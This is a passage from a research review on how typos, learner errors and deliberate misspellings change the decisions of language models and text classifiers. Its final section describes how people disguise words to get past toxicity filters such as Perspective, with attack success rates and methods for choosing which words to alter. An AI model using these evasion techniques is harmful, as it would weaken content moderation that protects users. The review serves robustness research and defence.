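| Czech: Romani children and teenagers | 20.3% |
| Czech: second-language learners | 22.1% |

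Learners of Czech made almost four times as many errors as native-speaking students. But native speakers in Czech web discussions made nearly three times as many as those students, so the setting matters as well as the writer's first language. Some of these errors may be deliberate, since Czech users sometimes choose to leave out accents.

Náplava and colleagues altered up to 30% of words and tested models that analyse sentence structure, recognise names and translate. Performance fell roughly in proportion to the number of errors, and the decline was similar for quite different mixes of errors. They conclude that the number of errors matters far more than their type.

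This fits less well with the findings of Yin and colleagues, whose searches used some types of error much more often than others. The two results are compatible if the harm from individual errors averages out when a program draws many at random, while a search picks the few that do the most damage. Some tasks also depend on one feature of the text. Converting the text to lower case reduced F1 for recognising names by more than 30 points in English and Czech, but by only 9 in German, where all nouns are capitalised, so a capital letter is weaker evidence that a word is a name.

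The size of the loss also depends on the task. On text with Czech learners' errors, the model that finds each word's dictionary form made about 20 times as many mistakes as on clean text, while the model that labels parts of speech made 8 times as many. The first model has to get every letter right. Classifying a whole text requires less precision, which suggests smaller losses, but the comparisons behind the conclusion about the amount of noise do not include text classification.

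The study also tested a translation model on real users' errors rather than simulated ones. It used 2,223 Czech sentences that users of a translation website had written and people later corrected by hand. The model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 43.3 on the original sentences and 50.9 on the corrected ones, so the errors lowered it by 7.6 points.

### Changing only the endings of words

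In *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) avoided the problem of synonyms by altering only inflections, the forms of a word that mark such things as tense and number. Language learners and speakers of some dialects often vary these forms. Their program, Morpheus, goes through a sentence word by word. For each noun, verb and adjective, it tries every alternative form, usually fewer than five, and keeps the one that pushes the model furthest towards a wrong answer. If the model still answers correctly at the end, Morpheus tries again from the last word to the first.

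In one example, "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" became "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and the model's answer changed from 2018 to "no answer". The table gives F1 scores on questions whose answers appear in the accompanying passage. SpanBERT is a version of BERT whose training is better suited to finding phrases.

| Model | Clean | Random inflections | Searched inflections |
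|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained only on answerable questions | 93.1 | 90.9 | 82.8 |
| BERT, trained on answerable and unanswerable questions | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| SpanBERT, trained on answerable and unanswerable questions | 88.5 | 84.9 | 69.5 |

The search did three to five times as much damage as random changes, a smaller ratio than Yin and colleagues found with film reviews. The random version here inflects every eligible word, which few writers would do, while the search stops as soon as the model fails. With a realistic number of random errors, the ratio would probably have been larger.

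BERT's performance dropped much more when it had been trained to answer "no answer" where appropriate. Tan and colleagues think this option leaves less room for small variations around each correct answer. A request classifier with an "other" category might fail in the same way, by putting ungrammatical messages in that category, but the experiment tested only question answering and translation.

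Crowdworkers who were native speakers of American English thought a person could have written 86% of the questions altered by Morpheus, and a less restricted group thought so of 94%. Nearly half of the sentences judged implausible had "am" or "been" in place of "is" or "are". Even the plausible sentences may contain errors that learners almost never make. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Morpheus selects errors because they harm the model, so the errors are not distributed like those of real second-language speakers.

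### Second-language English and typos together

Researchers have since tested much newer models, usually on whole passages of simulated second-language English. In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a widely applicable program for generating such text. It removes grammatical structures that learners at a chosen level of English have not usually mastered, replaces most of the advanced vocabulary, and then adds errors typical of speakers of a particular first language. To find those errors, the researchers ran a grammar checker on learners' essays and kept the errors that were significantly more common for one first language than for others at the same level. A language model applies the changes one at a time, and a second model rejects any that alter the meaning.

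Seven models lost up to 46.3% of their performance on simulated second-language English and up to 12.5% on simulated dialects. These are the largest drops across many combinations of model, task and variety of English, so typical losses were smaller.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, combined this method with the typo generator MulTypo. They gave each question to four models in four conditions: standard English, simulated second-language English, standard English with typos, and second-language English with typos. The simulated writers had a basic level of English and one of eight first languages. If $\Delta$ is the loss compared with clean standard English, the interaction is

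$$\delta=(\Delta_{\text{second language}}+\Delta_{\text{typos}})-\Delta_{\text{both}}.$$

If $\delta$ is zero, the two losses add up. If it is positive, the combined loss is smaller than their sum, perhaps because both losses come from the same questions. If it is negative, each makes the other worse.

The next table shows the results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The losses are in percentage points and are averages over the eight first languages, calculated from the published scores.

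| Model | Clean score | Second-language English | Typos in 10% of words | Typos in 70% of words | Second-language English and 70% typos | Interaction at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 15.3 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 19.7 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 16.4 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 21.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2 | 12.8 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 18.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2 | 20.7 | 10.5 | 19.1 | 27.0 | 12.8 |

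For three of the four models, the combined loss almost exactly equals the sum of the separate losses. Liu and colleagues report a much larger interaction for ChatGPT-5.2 in their text, 0.108 (10.8 points), but their published scores give values between −0.8 and 0.5 points, depending on the typo rate.

Llama's large interaction also looks doubtful. Its clean score is identical to Qwen's, and typos in 10% of the words lower its score by 10.5 points in standard English but only about 0.9 in second-language English. A mistake in the clean score would explain this pattern. The formula counts that score twice in the separate losses and once in the combined loss, so a one-point error in it changes the interaction by one point. With a clean score of 60, the interaction would be 3.6 points instead of 12.8.

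Results on the other two tasks with fixed answers were similar. On school-level arithmetic problems, the interaction averaged 0.1 points over all models and typo rates, though individual values varied by several points. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, second-language English lowered scores by 10 to 12 points, severe typos by about 3, and both together by 13 to 16. For such tasks, adding the separate losses gives a good first estimate of the combined loss, although Liu and colleagues stress that the effect is not simply additive.

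Open-ended tasks gave less regular results. In a test of following instructions, DeepSeek's score fell by 0.6 points with second-language English and by 19.2 with severe typos, the reverse of the pattern on MMLU. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) also reports that errors in a prompt made models follow instructions less well but did not reduce the quality of their translations. Losses in following instructions may matter less when a company uses a language model as a classifier, because its developers normally write the instructions and only the message to be classified contains the user's errors.

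The size of the second-language losses on MMLU is harder to interpret. These losses are far larger than those from typos in 10% of the words, but the simulation changes vocabulary as well as grammar, and a simpler word may not have the exact meaning that an exam question needs. The simulation can also produce very broken sentences. In one example from Lee and colleagues, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" becomes "Joe has twice many car Robert". Complaints rarely depend on such exact wording, so a complaint classifier would probably have smaller losses.

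### Unequal effects on second-language writers

Corrected texts show that some groups make more errors than others, but the rates are hard to compare because the texts differ in subject, marking and the writers' access to spelling checkers. Claims about how these errors affect a classifier's accuracy are largely inferences.

Combining two of the studies gives a rough estimate of the gap between native speakers and learners. Random grammatical errors in 14.4% of the words changed 4.7% of BERT's correct decisions on film reviews. If the damage is proportional to the number of errors, as Náplava and colleagues found for other tasks, errors at the rate of native-speaking students (4.7% of words) would change about 1.5% of correct decisions, and errors at the rate of learners on the writing-practice site (11.7%) would change about 3.8%. That is a difference of about 23 per 1,000 correct decisions.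 This is only an illustration, because the learners' errors include spelling and punctuation and BERT is an old model, but it is a more realistic estimate of the gap than the 33.5% from the search.

Second-language writers also have fewer ways to avoid the problem. They can fix a typo when they reread a message, but not a preposition error they made because they don't know the correct preposition. If the classifier sends the message to the wrong department, they may make the same error when they rewrite it.

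In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real users' Chinese requests for help with writing into English at different levels of skill, then gave 5,000 of the English versions to 34 open models. Misspellings and grammatical mistakes mostly did not carry over into the responses, but weak vocabulary, organisation and content did. For each dimension of fluency kept in the analysis, one more point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. A classifier produces only a category, so it cannot copy a writer's style, but it could still misclassify a text because of an unusual choice of words that no grammar checker would mark.

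Real learners may also write shorter sentences and use common words. A simulation misses these habits, which could make learners' messages easier to classify than a native speaker's. In Liu and colleagues' results, models' performance fell most on the simulated English of native Arabic and Spanish speakers and least on that of native French speakers. This ranking depends on the rules that the program applied for each language, so it does not measure how well the models understand people from those groups.

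Two comparisons on real messages would separate these effects. The first would run the classifier on learners' messages and on corrected versions of them, to measure the harm from the errors. The second would compare the classifier's accuracy on uncorrected messages from learners and native speakers making similar requests, to measure the overall gap between the groups, including any advantage from simpler wording. The overall gap could be smaller than the harm from errors, or larger if the classifier also has trouble with correct but unfamiliar phrasing.

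## Measurements of why an error changes a decision

Attack success rates and accuracy losses measure how much harm errors do, but not how they do it. Researchers have three main explanations. A misspelling can break a familiar word into pieces that carry little meaning for the model, an error can change a word the decision depends on, and an error can itself be evidence for a category, as "sooorry" is evidence of strong feeling. Some support for these explanations comes from interventions, in which researchers change one thing, such as how a model splits words, and keep the rest the same. Other support is only a correlation between two measurements, which a third factor could explain.

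### Familiar words in unfamiliar pieces

A model that uses subword tokens receives numbers instead of letters. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of several hundred values that training has adjusted to reflect how people use the token. If "doctor" is a single token, its vector reflects every sentence in the training data that mentions a doctor. The tokenizer probably splits the typo "doctro" into two tokens, perhaps "doc" and "tro". The vector for "doc" also reflects documents and nicknames, and "tro" has no meaning of its own. The model then has to combine the two into something close to "doctor", and the extra token shifts every later word by one position.

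*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) reports that BERT's tokenizer splits "inspird", a typo for "inspire", into "ins", "pi" and "rd". Other typos leave more of the word intact, as when "robustnesss" becomes "robust", "ness" and "s". In tests on film reviews, extra letters did the least damage and wrong keys did the most, which the paper attributes to how BERT splits the misspelled words. The pattern fits that explanation, but the tests did not vary the tokenizer, so this part of the evidence is a correlation.

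Benamar, Grouin and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Tokenizers Impact on OOVs Representation with Transformers Models*, measured how far a misspelling moves a word's vector in two French models, CamemBERT and FlauBERT. They drew 100 misspelled words from each of three collections and compared each word's vector $u$ with the vector $v$ of its correct spelling, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

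This equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The table shows the averages.

| Source of the words | Example | CamemBERT | FlauBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | "xonditions" for "conditions" | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Scanned medical journal, 1887 to 1900 | "injoction" for "injection" | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Customers' emails to an energy company | "cordiallement" for "cordialement" | 0.27 | 0.34 |

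The models' token lists included all the correctly spelled words from the laws but not the medical terms. A typo in a legal text therefore replaced one well-trained vector with the vectors of fragments. The medical terms were split into fragments even when spelled correctly, and a misspelling could leave some of those fragments unchanged. This would explain why the words from the laws moved furthest, although the collections also differ in their subjects and kinds of error.

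Similar misspellings often had quite different effects, and Benamar and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict the effect of a small misspelling from its form. This helps explain why a search finds harmful typos that look no worse than harmless ones.

Similarity scores are easy to overinterpret, however. When the researchers added each word's part of speech to the input, the averages rose to between 0.56 and 0.93, but some of that rise may have come from both spellings receiving the same tag. A vector can also change a lot without altering the decision if the other words provide enough evidence.

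### The same model with different tokenizers

To test whether the tokenizer matters, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 language models that shared the same design, starting values and mix of training text but each used a different tokenizer. Each model had about a billion parameters, not counting its token vectors. The main test used 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, in five languages, and native speakers wrote altered versions of each. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that a model lost. "Noise" covers typos, missing spaces, scanning errors and look-alike characters.

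| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar errors, English | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | All alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| ByT5 | 4% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2 | 11% | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| Tekken | 18% | 14% | 21% | 27% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 15% | 21% | 24% |

ByT5 treats every byte as a token, so each letter of plain English text is one token. "Doctor" and "doctro" then differ only in the order of their last two tokens, and neither breaks into unfamiliar pieces. ByT5 lost less performance than any other model from English spelling and grammar errors, but its loss from English noise was close to the average. Unfamiliar pieces can't explain that loss, so part of the damage must have another cause, such as the difficulty of recognising a word from an unusual sequence of letters.

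TokenMonster did best overall, with a list of only 32,000 tokens learned from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest this is because it splits the same word more consistently. For instance, it uses the same token for "hello" at the start of a text and after a space, while many tokenizers use two different ones. This is plausible but untested, because the tokenizers also differ in other ways, including their size, splitting rules and training text.

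The study concludes that the tokenizer affects robustness more than model size does. Models with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer lost 26% of their accuracy at 300 million parameters, 26% at one billion and 22% at seven billion. But the conclusion depends heavily on one unusual tokenizer, TokenMonster. Without it, the losses for the other 13 tokenizers range only from 22% to 27%, which is hardly wider than the range across model sizes. The overall averages also include text in decorative Unicode characters, which has little to do with typing errors and on which the models lost 53% of their accuracy on average.

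This is still the most direct intervention on tokenization among these studies. Because each model trained on 100 billion tokens, the amount of text differed by tokenizer, with about 100 gigabytes for ByT5 and 471 for Gemma-2. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount of text did not explain the differences in robustness.

### Text as an image

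PIXEL takes an image of the text as input, so it doesn't use tokens. It learned by filling in hidden patches of such images, made from English sources similar to BERT's. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* trained both models on 24,000 clean examples per task and tested them on text with typos from the MulTypo generator. With typos in 40% of the words, BERT's input grew by about 30%, or roughly one extra token for each misspelled word. PIXEL's input shrank by about 1%, probably because some typos delete letters.

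The next table gives accuracy in per cent. RoBERTa, which also uses subword tokens, served as a reference.

| Words with typos | BERT, film reviews | PIXEL, film reviews | RoBERTa, film reviews | BERT, MNLI | PIXEL, MNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3 | 85.5 | 93.9 | 76.2 | 62.2 | 83.2 |
| 5% | 89.9 | 85.2 | 93.3 | 73.7 | 60.9 | 81.2 |
| 10% | 87.5 | 85.1 | 91.6 | 69.0 | 61.1 | 77.4 |
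| 20% | 84.2 | 81.7 | 89.0 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 72.8 |
| 40% | 73.5 | 82.6 | 86.1 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 67.2 |

PIXEL lost far less accuracy than BERT. Its clean accuracy was closer to guessing, so it had less to lose, but it also lost a smaller share of its margin over guessing. With typos in 40% of the words, BERT lost 44% of its margin on film reviews and PIXEL lost 8%. On MNLI, BERT lost 42% and PIXEL lost 15%. PIXEL overtook BERT only on film reviews at the highest typo rate. With typos in 5% of the words, which is closer to the rate in people's messages, BERT was still 4.7 points ahead on film reviews and 12.8 on MNLI.

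RoBERTa's results weaken the case that tokens caused BERT's losses. On film reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only 7.8 points at the highest typo rate, compared with 18.8 for BERT, and it beat PIXEL at every rate on both tasks. RoBERTa's much larger training set may have included more misspellings. BERT and PIXEL also differ in design, training method and form of input, and the study acknowledges that it does not isolate the causes. BERT's longer inputs are correlated with its lower accuracy, but input length is a sign of fragmentation and may not itself reduce accuracy.

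### Which word the error hits

Fragmenting a word matters only if the decision depends on that word. Sun and colleagues tested this on BERT with single-sentence film reviews. They estimated each word's influence from the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the word's vector would change the model's loss. The loss is higher when the model gives the correct category a lower probability. They then put typos in the words with the largest gradients, the words with the smallest, or words picked at random. Accuracy before adding typos was 92.9%.

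| Typos allowed | Largest gradient | Smallest gradient | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.7% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 89.0% | 74.8% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 87.2% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 83.9% | 39.3% |

One typo in the most influential word cost 23.9 points, while ten typos in the least influential words cost only 9.0. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 22.6 points, which matches a second table with a slightly different score.)

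In the column for random words, only the choice of word is random. The published procedure tries several typos in that word and stops as soon as one changes the decision, so the column does not show the average damage its heading suggests. The last row is consistent with this, because a search for wrong decisions can push accuracy on a two-category task much below 50%, but random damage should not. Accuracy in the column for the largest gradient stops falling after about seven typos because the program keeps returning to words it has already misspelled.

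This experiment is an intervention in which the researchers changed only the chosen words, and it shows that the choice of word matters a great deal. It doesn't fully separate a word's influence from the way the word splits into pieces when misspelled. "Inspire" is longer and rarer than "it", so a typo may also leave it in less recognisable pieces. A cleaner test would misspell the same word in the same way in two sets of reviews, one where the classifier's decision depends on that word and one where it doesn't.

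Sun and colleagues also tested two older neural classifiers on the typos that had harmed BERT. One looked up each whole word in a list, and the other also used short letter sequences. A single typo lowered their scores by 6.4 and 5.9 points, compared with 22.6 for BERT, so different models seem to share some influential words. The smaller drops don't show that the older classifiers are more robust, because the search had chosen typos that fooled BERT.

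People are less likely to notice the typos that harm the model. Ten readers looked at 100 reviews for three seconds each. With five typos per review, they spotted an error in 41 reviews when the typos were in the least influential words, but in only 19 when they were in the most influential ones. In "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", the typo stands out but doesn't change BERT's decision. If writers proofread in the same way, the typos they miss may be more harmful than the ones they fix. This is a guess, since writers checking their own messages have more than three seconds and know what they meant to write.

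### Detecting a grammatical error without correcting for it

Most grammatical errors consist of ordinary words, so fragmentation does not explain the harm they do. Yin and colleagues therefore looked for signs of grammatical errors inside BERT, RoBERTa and ELMo. They froze each model and attached a small classifier, or probe, to one layer at a time. For each of eight error types, they trained the probe on 8,000 sentences, half of them with errors, to tell whether a sentence was correct. If a simple probe succeeds, the layer's vectors must contain information about the error.

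The researchers also checked whether the probe located the error, which they had not trained it to do. They counted a success if the faulty word was among the two words that the probe weighted most. The table gives averages over the error types. The input layer holds vectors that do not yet depend on the surrounding words.

| Model | Detects an error, input layer | Detects an error, best layer | Finds its position, input layer | Finds its position, best layer |
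|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 65.8% | 84.3% | 18.7% | 63.3% |
| BERT | 64.7% | 87.8% | 48.6% | 79.3% |
| RoBERTa | 66.0% | 90.4% | 53.4% | 80.3% |

Random guessing would be 50% accurate at detecting errors. In BERT, the middle layers (seven to nine of twelve) were best at detecting errors, but higher layers were better at locating verb and agreement errors, which often depend on a distant word. Wrong word order was the hardest error to detect in all three models.

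Despite these results, a classifier built on RoBERTa can still fail on text with errors. In the same researchers' tests, a greedy search changed 31.1% of its correct decisions on film reviews. A sentiment classifier is trained to separate positive from negative reviews, and that training does not reward it for using information about grammar. Even if it used that information to locate a faulty word, it would still have to work out which word the writer meant, as a reader does with a wrong preposition. The probes also used frozen models, and training for a task such as sentiment changes the layers and may weaken the signal.

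The probe results are therefore correlational. They show that a layer contains information about errors, but not that the model uses it. To show that the model uses it, researchers would have to remove the information from the layer and check whether the classifier's decisions change.

Yin and colleagues' cloze test comes closer to showing how an error spreads. They took about 12,500 pairs of sentences from NUCLE that differ in one word, one as the student wrote it and one as the instructor corrected it. They then hid another word near the error in both sentences and had BERT predict it. The effect of the error on the hidden word $w_j$ is

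$$d_j=p(w_j\mid\text{correct sentence})-p(w_j\mid\text{sentence with the error}).$$

When "this group of people" became "these group of people", the probability BERT gave to "group" fell by 0.41, while the probability of the next word, "of", fell by only 0.02. Article errors mainly affected the next few words, and agreement errors mainly affected the word just before the verb, which is often its subject. Only one word differs within each pair, so the test is an intervention on the text. But it measures BERT's word predictions, and the researchers did not connect the drops to changed classifications. A wrong article might change a decision about a review by disturbing how the model interprets the noun that follows, but they did not test this.

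### What context can restore

But context can also make up for a damaged word. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, studied words with scrambled letters, which people can often read if the first and last letters stay in place. They sorted the inner letters of every word into alphabetical order, so "from" and "form" both became "form". They wanted to know how often such collisions occur and whether context resolves them.

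When the letters between the first and last are sorted, 1,372 of the nearly 1.1 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, or about 0.12%, have the same form as another word. Some of these words are very common. Based on their average frequency, they account for about 2.5 million occurrences, or about 2.5% of the corpus's roughly 100 million words. When the first and last letters are sorted too, the words that share a form make up 1.27% of distinct words and more than a third of running text.

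The researchers then hid each of these words in its original sentence and compared the scores that BERT gave to the words that share the sorted form. BERT scored the right word highest 96.6% of the time when only the inner letters were sorted and 97.0% when all were. With inner letters sorted, BERT would therefore misidentify fewer than one word in a thousand of running text from context. It chose correctly between "from" and "form" in 99.7% of cases, but between "spectre" and "sceptre" in only 39.1%, because both fit many of the same sentences. Some of the success may come from word frequency, since always guessing the more common word of a pair would also do well.

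In this test, BERT had error-free context and only a few candidates to choose from. A message with several typos provides neither, because the errors also damage the context. Sperduti and Moreo also cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that large language models rely more on the shape of a scrambled word than on its context. A model may therefore not make full use of the context even when it contains enough information to identify a word.

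Sperduti and Moreo trained three small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia: one on clean text, one on text with the inner letters of words sorted, and one on text with all letters sorted in words of four or more letters. The clean model averaged 0.712 on eight language tasks, the inner-letter model 0.675 and the all-letter model 0.694. With four times as much training, the inner-letter model reached 0.709, but they did not give the clean model the same extra training, so some gap may remain when both are trained equally.

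This experiment, which alters the training text, helps explain why fragmentation does harm. Sorting always turns "person" into "peorsn", so the model can learn the odd string like any other word. Strange spellings therefore do little harm if they are consistent and the model has trained on them, whereas random typos meet neither condition. This fits the earlier finding that classifiers cope well with habitual abbreviations such as "recd".

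### Errors as evidence for a category

A classifier is sometimes right to change its decision because of an unusual spelling. Gray, Danforth and Dodds examined stretched words such as "heellllp" in roughly 100 billion tweets written over eight years. Such words are common on social media and rare in formal writing, and they could help a classifier detect strong feeling.

*Do Word Embeddings Capture Spelling Variation?* (Nguyen and Grieve, 2020) studied whether word vectors reflect nonstandard spellings. Sperduti and Moreo report that both skip-gram and a method that uses letter sequences handled lengthened words such as "sooorry" well, even though skip-gram learns a word's vector only from the words around it and ignores its letters. Nguyen and Grieve also suggest a link between how deliberate a variation is and how far its vector lies from that of the standard spelling. This evidence is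 correlational. A causal test would replace only the lengthened words with their standard forms and measure whether a sentiment classifier becomes less accurate.

The value of an error as evidence depends on how much more often it occurs in one category than in another. If $m$ is the presence of a misspelling, and $A$ and $B$ are two categories, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid m)}{P(B\mid m)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(m\mid A)}{P(m\mid B)}.$$

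As an invented example, suppose that 10% of a company's incoming emails are phishing (attempts to trick people into revealing passwords), and that 30% of phishing emails but only 5% of genuine ones contain a misspelling. A misspelling then raises the probability of phishing from 10% to 40%, and its absence lowers it to about 8%. If the company runs a spelling corrector first, the filter loses this information. Misspellings also stop being useful to the filter if phishers start to check their spelling as carefully as everyone else.

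Errors could be evidence of a human author in a detector of machine-written text, because language models rarely make typos. Adding a typo to a machine-written essay doesn't change who wrote it, so if the detector then labeled the essay "human", a robustness test would count that as a failure. But if typos are more common in human writing, the new label is a reasonable response to the evidence. Training the detector to ignore typos would make it harder to fool and might also make it less accurate on unaltered essays.

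The probes for grammatical errors are an extreme example of classifiers that depend on errors. Half of their sentences were correct, and a program had inserted an error into each of the others. Correcting every sentence first would remove the only systematic difference between the two groups and reduce the probes' accuracy to about 50%. The same correction would probably do little harm to a classifier that sorts complaints by subject, and it might help.

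## Deliberate misspellings by users and audits of working filters

People who misspell a word to evade a filter still want readers to recognise it. Spammers were already altering the names of drugs and other products in this way when many spam filters simply learned a weight for each word. Such a filter has no weight for a spelling it has never seen, so the altered name doesn't affect the email's score. The trick can stop working once people have marked enough of these emails as spam. The altered name then becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct one, because a genuine email may mention a drug but is unlikely to contain the same misspelling.

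In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues showed that small changes in spelling could also mislead Perspective, a service from Google and Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) lists four published attacks on Perspective and the scores the same altered comments received in 2022. Doubling a letter in an insult had originally lowered one comment's score from 0.84 to 0.20, but the altered comment scored 0.88 in 2022. Putting a full stop inside another insult had lowered a comment's score from 0.80 to 0.13, but that altered comment scored 0.86 in 2022. The other two attacks had lost only part of their effect. A comment with a letter replaced in a swear word scored 0.55 in 2022, compared with 0.79 for the original comment when the attack was published. One with look-alike characters scored 0.74, compared with 0.92 for its original.

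Four examples are too few to show how robust Perspective had become. Its developers may have trained it on the published attacks, but that would help little against other spellings. Ye and colleagues report that disguised spellings taken from people's comments still worked against it.

### Spellings taken from people's comments

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, wrote a program called ANTHRO to collect such disguises. It searched more than 18 million sentences from nine datasets. The researchers chose datasets that contain offensive posts or sensitive search queries because people are likely to disguise words in such text.

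ANTHRO gives each word a code for its sound, using an extended version of Soundex, a system for matching surnames that sound alike. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The extended version also treats a symbol as the letter it resembles and can keep the first two characters to avoid matching words that have little in common. To find disguised spellings of a word, ANTHRO looks up every string with the same code and, in the main tests, keeps those that differ from the word by at most one edit.

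This produced more than 600,000 spellings, but not all of them are disguises. Ye and colleagues point out that ANTHRO can match two ordinary words merely because they sound alike. It also can't distinguish deliberate misspellings from accidental ones.

Le and colleagues then checked whether people use the spellings that attack programs generate. The table compares ANTHRO with TextBugger and DeepWordBug, two early typo attacks, and with VIPER, which replaces letters with accented or look-alike characters. The version of DeepWordBug in this test also used look-alike characters.

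| Program | Altered forms of five offensive words that at least 50 Reddit users had written | Altered forms of over 3,000 offensive words that appeared in 34 million news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (16,000 of 29,000) |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of 19,000) |

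ANTHRO was bound to do well in this comparison, since it takes its spellings from people's writing. The percentages also make TextBugger look less realistic than it is. TextBugger produced about 11,000 forms that people had written in news comments, not far short of ANTHRO's 16,000, but it also produced about 141,000 that didn't appear there. A tester could make it much more realistic by discarding the forms that nobody uses.

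To compare the programs, Le and colleagues had each one try to alter toxic, hateful or bullying posts so that a classifier would accept them as harmless. ANTHRO used the same kind of greedy search as TextBugger but could choose only from the collected spellings. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the three types of post.

| Program | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, with accents removed first |
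|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 83% | 79% | 79% |
| ANTHRO | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 44% | 48% |
| VIPER | 7% | 100% | 10% |

The paper's abstract gives higher averages for ANTHRO, about 83% and 91%, presumably for other conditions or another version of the attack. Limiting the search to spellings that people have used hardly weakened the attack. ANTHRO did better against RoBERTa than against BERT partly because the RoBERTa model tested distinguishes capital from small letters, and people often disguise a word by changing its capitalization. VIPER fooled RoBERTa every time with accented letters, which people rarely use as a disguise, but these were the easiest changes to undo, and its success almost disappeared once a program removed the accents.

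These success rates estimate the worst case for a realistic set of spellings, not how often people get past such classifiers. People invented the spellings, but the search chose which words to alter and could try many forms of each until the decision changed.

Ye and colleagues built the test set *NoisyHate* from ANTHRO's spellings and clean sentences from a collection of about two million public comments. In each sentence, they used a version of BERT to find the word that most affected the toxicity score, and replaced only that word. They drew the new spelling at random, giving rarer types of disguise a better chance, rather than searching for one that changed a classifier's decision. The types of disguise were repeated letters, missing letters, symbols or foreign characters, changed capitals, and capitals that pick out a second word inside the first. After human checks, 1,339 sentences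 remained.

The errors in *NoisyHate* are therefore hybrid errors in influential words. Because Ye and colleagues favoured the rarer disguises, the set does not show how often people use each type. An average over the set can also hide large differences between types. Four spelling correctors restored 58% to 76% of the altered words overall, but 87% to 96% of those with changed capitals and 32% to 81% of those with symbols or foreign characters. A classifier can also handle changed capitals by converting all text to lower case.

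*HateCheck*, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, is a set of functional tests that each check a particular ability. It includes hand-written cases with altered spellings, so developers can see which type of alteration a classifier misses. Writing cases by hand makes it easier to keep the correct label clear. But the cases reflect what researchers expect evaders to do, so a classifier that scores well may still miss disguises the researchers did not think of.

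### How much disguise readers can follow

Disguising more of a message may make it more likely to get past a filter, but it also makes the message harder to read. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) illustrate this trade-off with three versions of a nine-word hateful sentence, with letters masked in all nine words, in four words and in two. They argue that people will usually disguise only the few words they expect a filter to catch, because the intended audience may not understand the message otherwise.

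Aggarwal and Zesch did not test how well readers understood the three versions, but the checks for *NoisyHate* provide some evidence. Five workers compared each altered sentence with the clean one, clicked on the altered word and rated the quality of the alteration. Ye and colleagues removed cases where workers failed to locate the word, and the workers approved 78.4% of the remaining 1,707 sentences. Approval was highest, at 88.8%, for capitals that pick out a second word. The workers rejected more than 30% of the disguises that removed letters or replaced them with symbols, probably because the lost letters make the original word harder to recover.

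These approval rates may overstate how easy the disguises are to read, because someone reading a real comment doesn't have the clean version beside it. Regular members of a forum may do better than the workers because they know its usual spellings. Le and colleagues found that readers relied on their experience of Reddit or YouTube comments to judge whether a spelling looked natural. In their tests with readers, ANTHRO outperformed TextBugger by more than 50% on preserving meaning and by 40% on looking like human writing.

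Evaders who can disguise only one or two words need to choose the right ones. To find out which words people would choose, Aggarwal and Zesch gave three social media users 100 hateful posts and asked them to mark the three words in each post that someone trying to fool a filter would be most likely to alter. The participants agreed fairly well, scoring 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers made a ranked list of words from these choices, then altered one listed word in each test post.

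They compared this with other ways of choosing words, using 12 classifiers and 12 types of alteration. The table gives the average relative loss in F1 for hateful posts, on the dataset the participants' posts came from.

| Words altered | Relative loss in F1 |
|---|---|
| Every word of more than three letters | 16% |
| One word, from the participants' list | 13% |
| One word, from a list based on a model's internal values | 13% |
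| One word, from published lists of hateful words | 11% |
| One random noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 5% |
| One random word | 3% |

Disguising a word from the participants' list did more than four times as much damage as disguising a random word, and as much as disguising one chosen with information from inside a model. People can guess which words a classifier relies on without seeing its probabilities, at least when the hatred is in a few obvious words. A test that disguises words at random, even realistically, would therefore seriously underestimate the damage from people trying to evade the filter.

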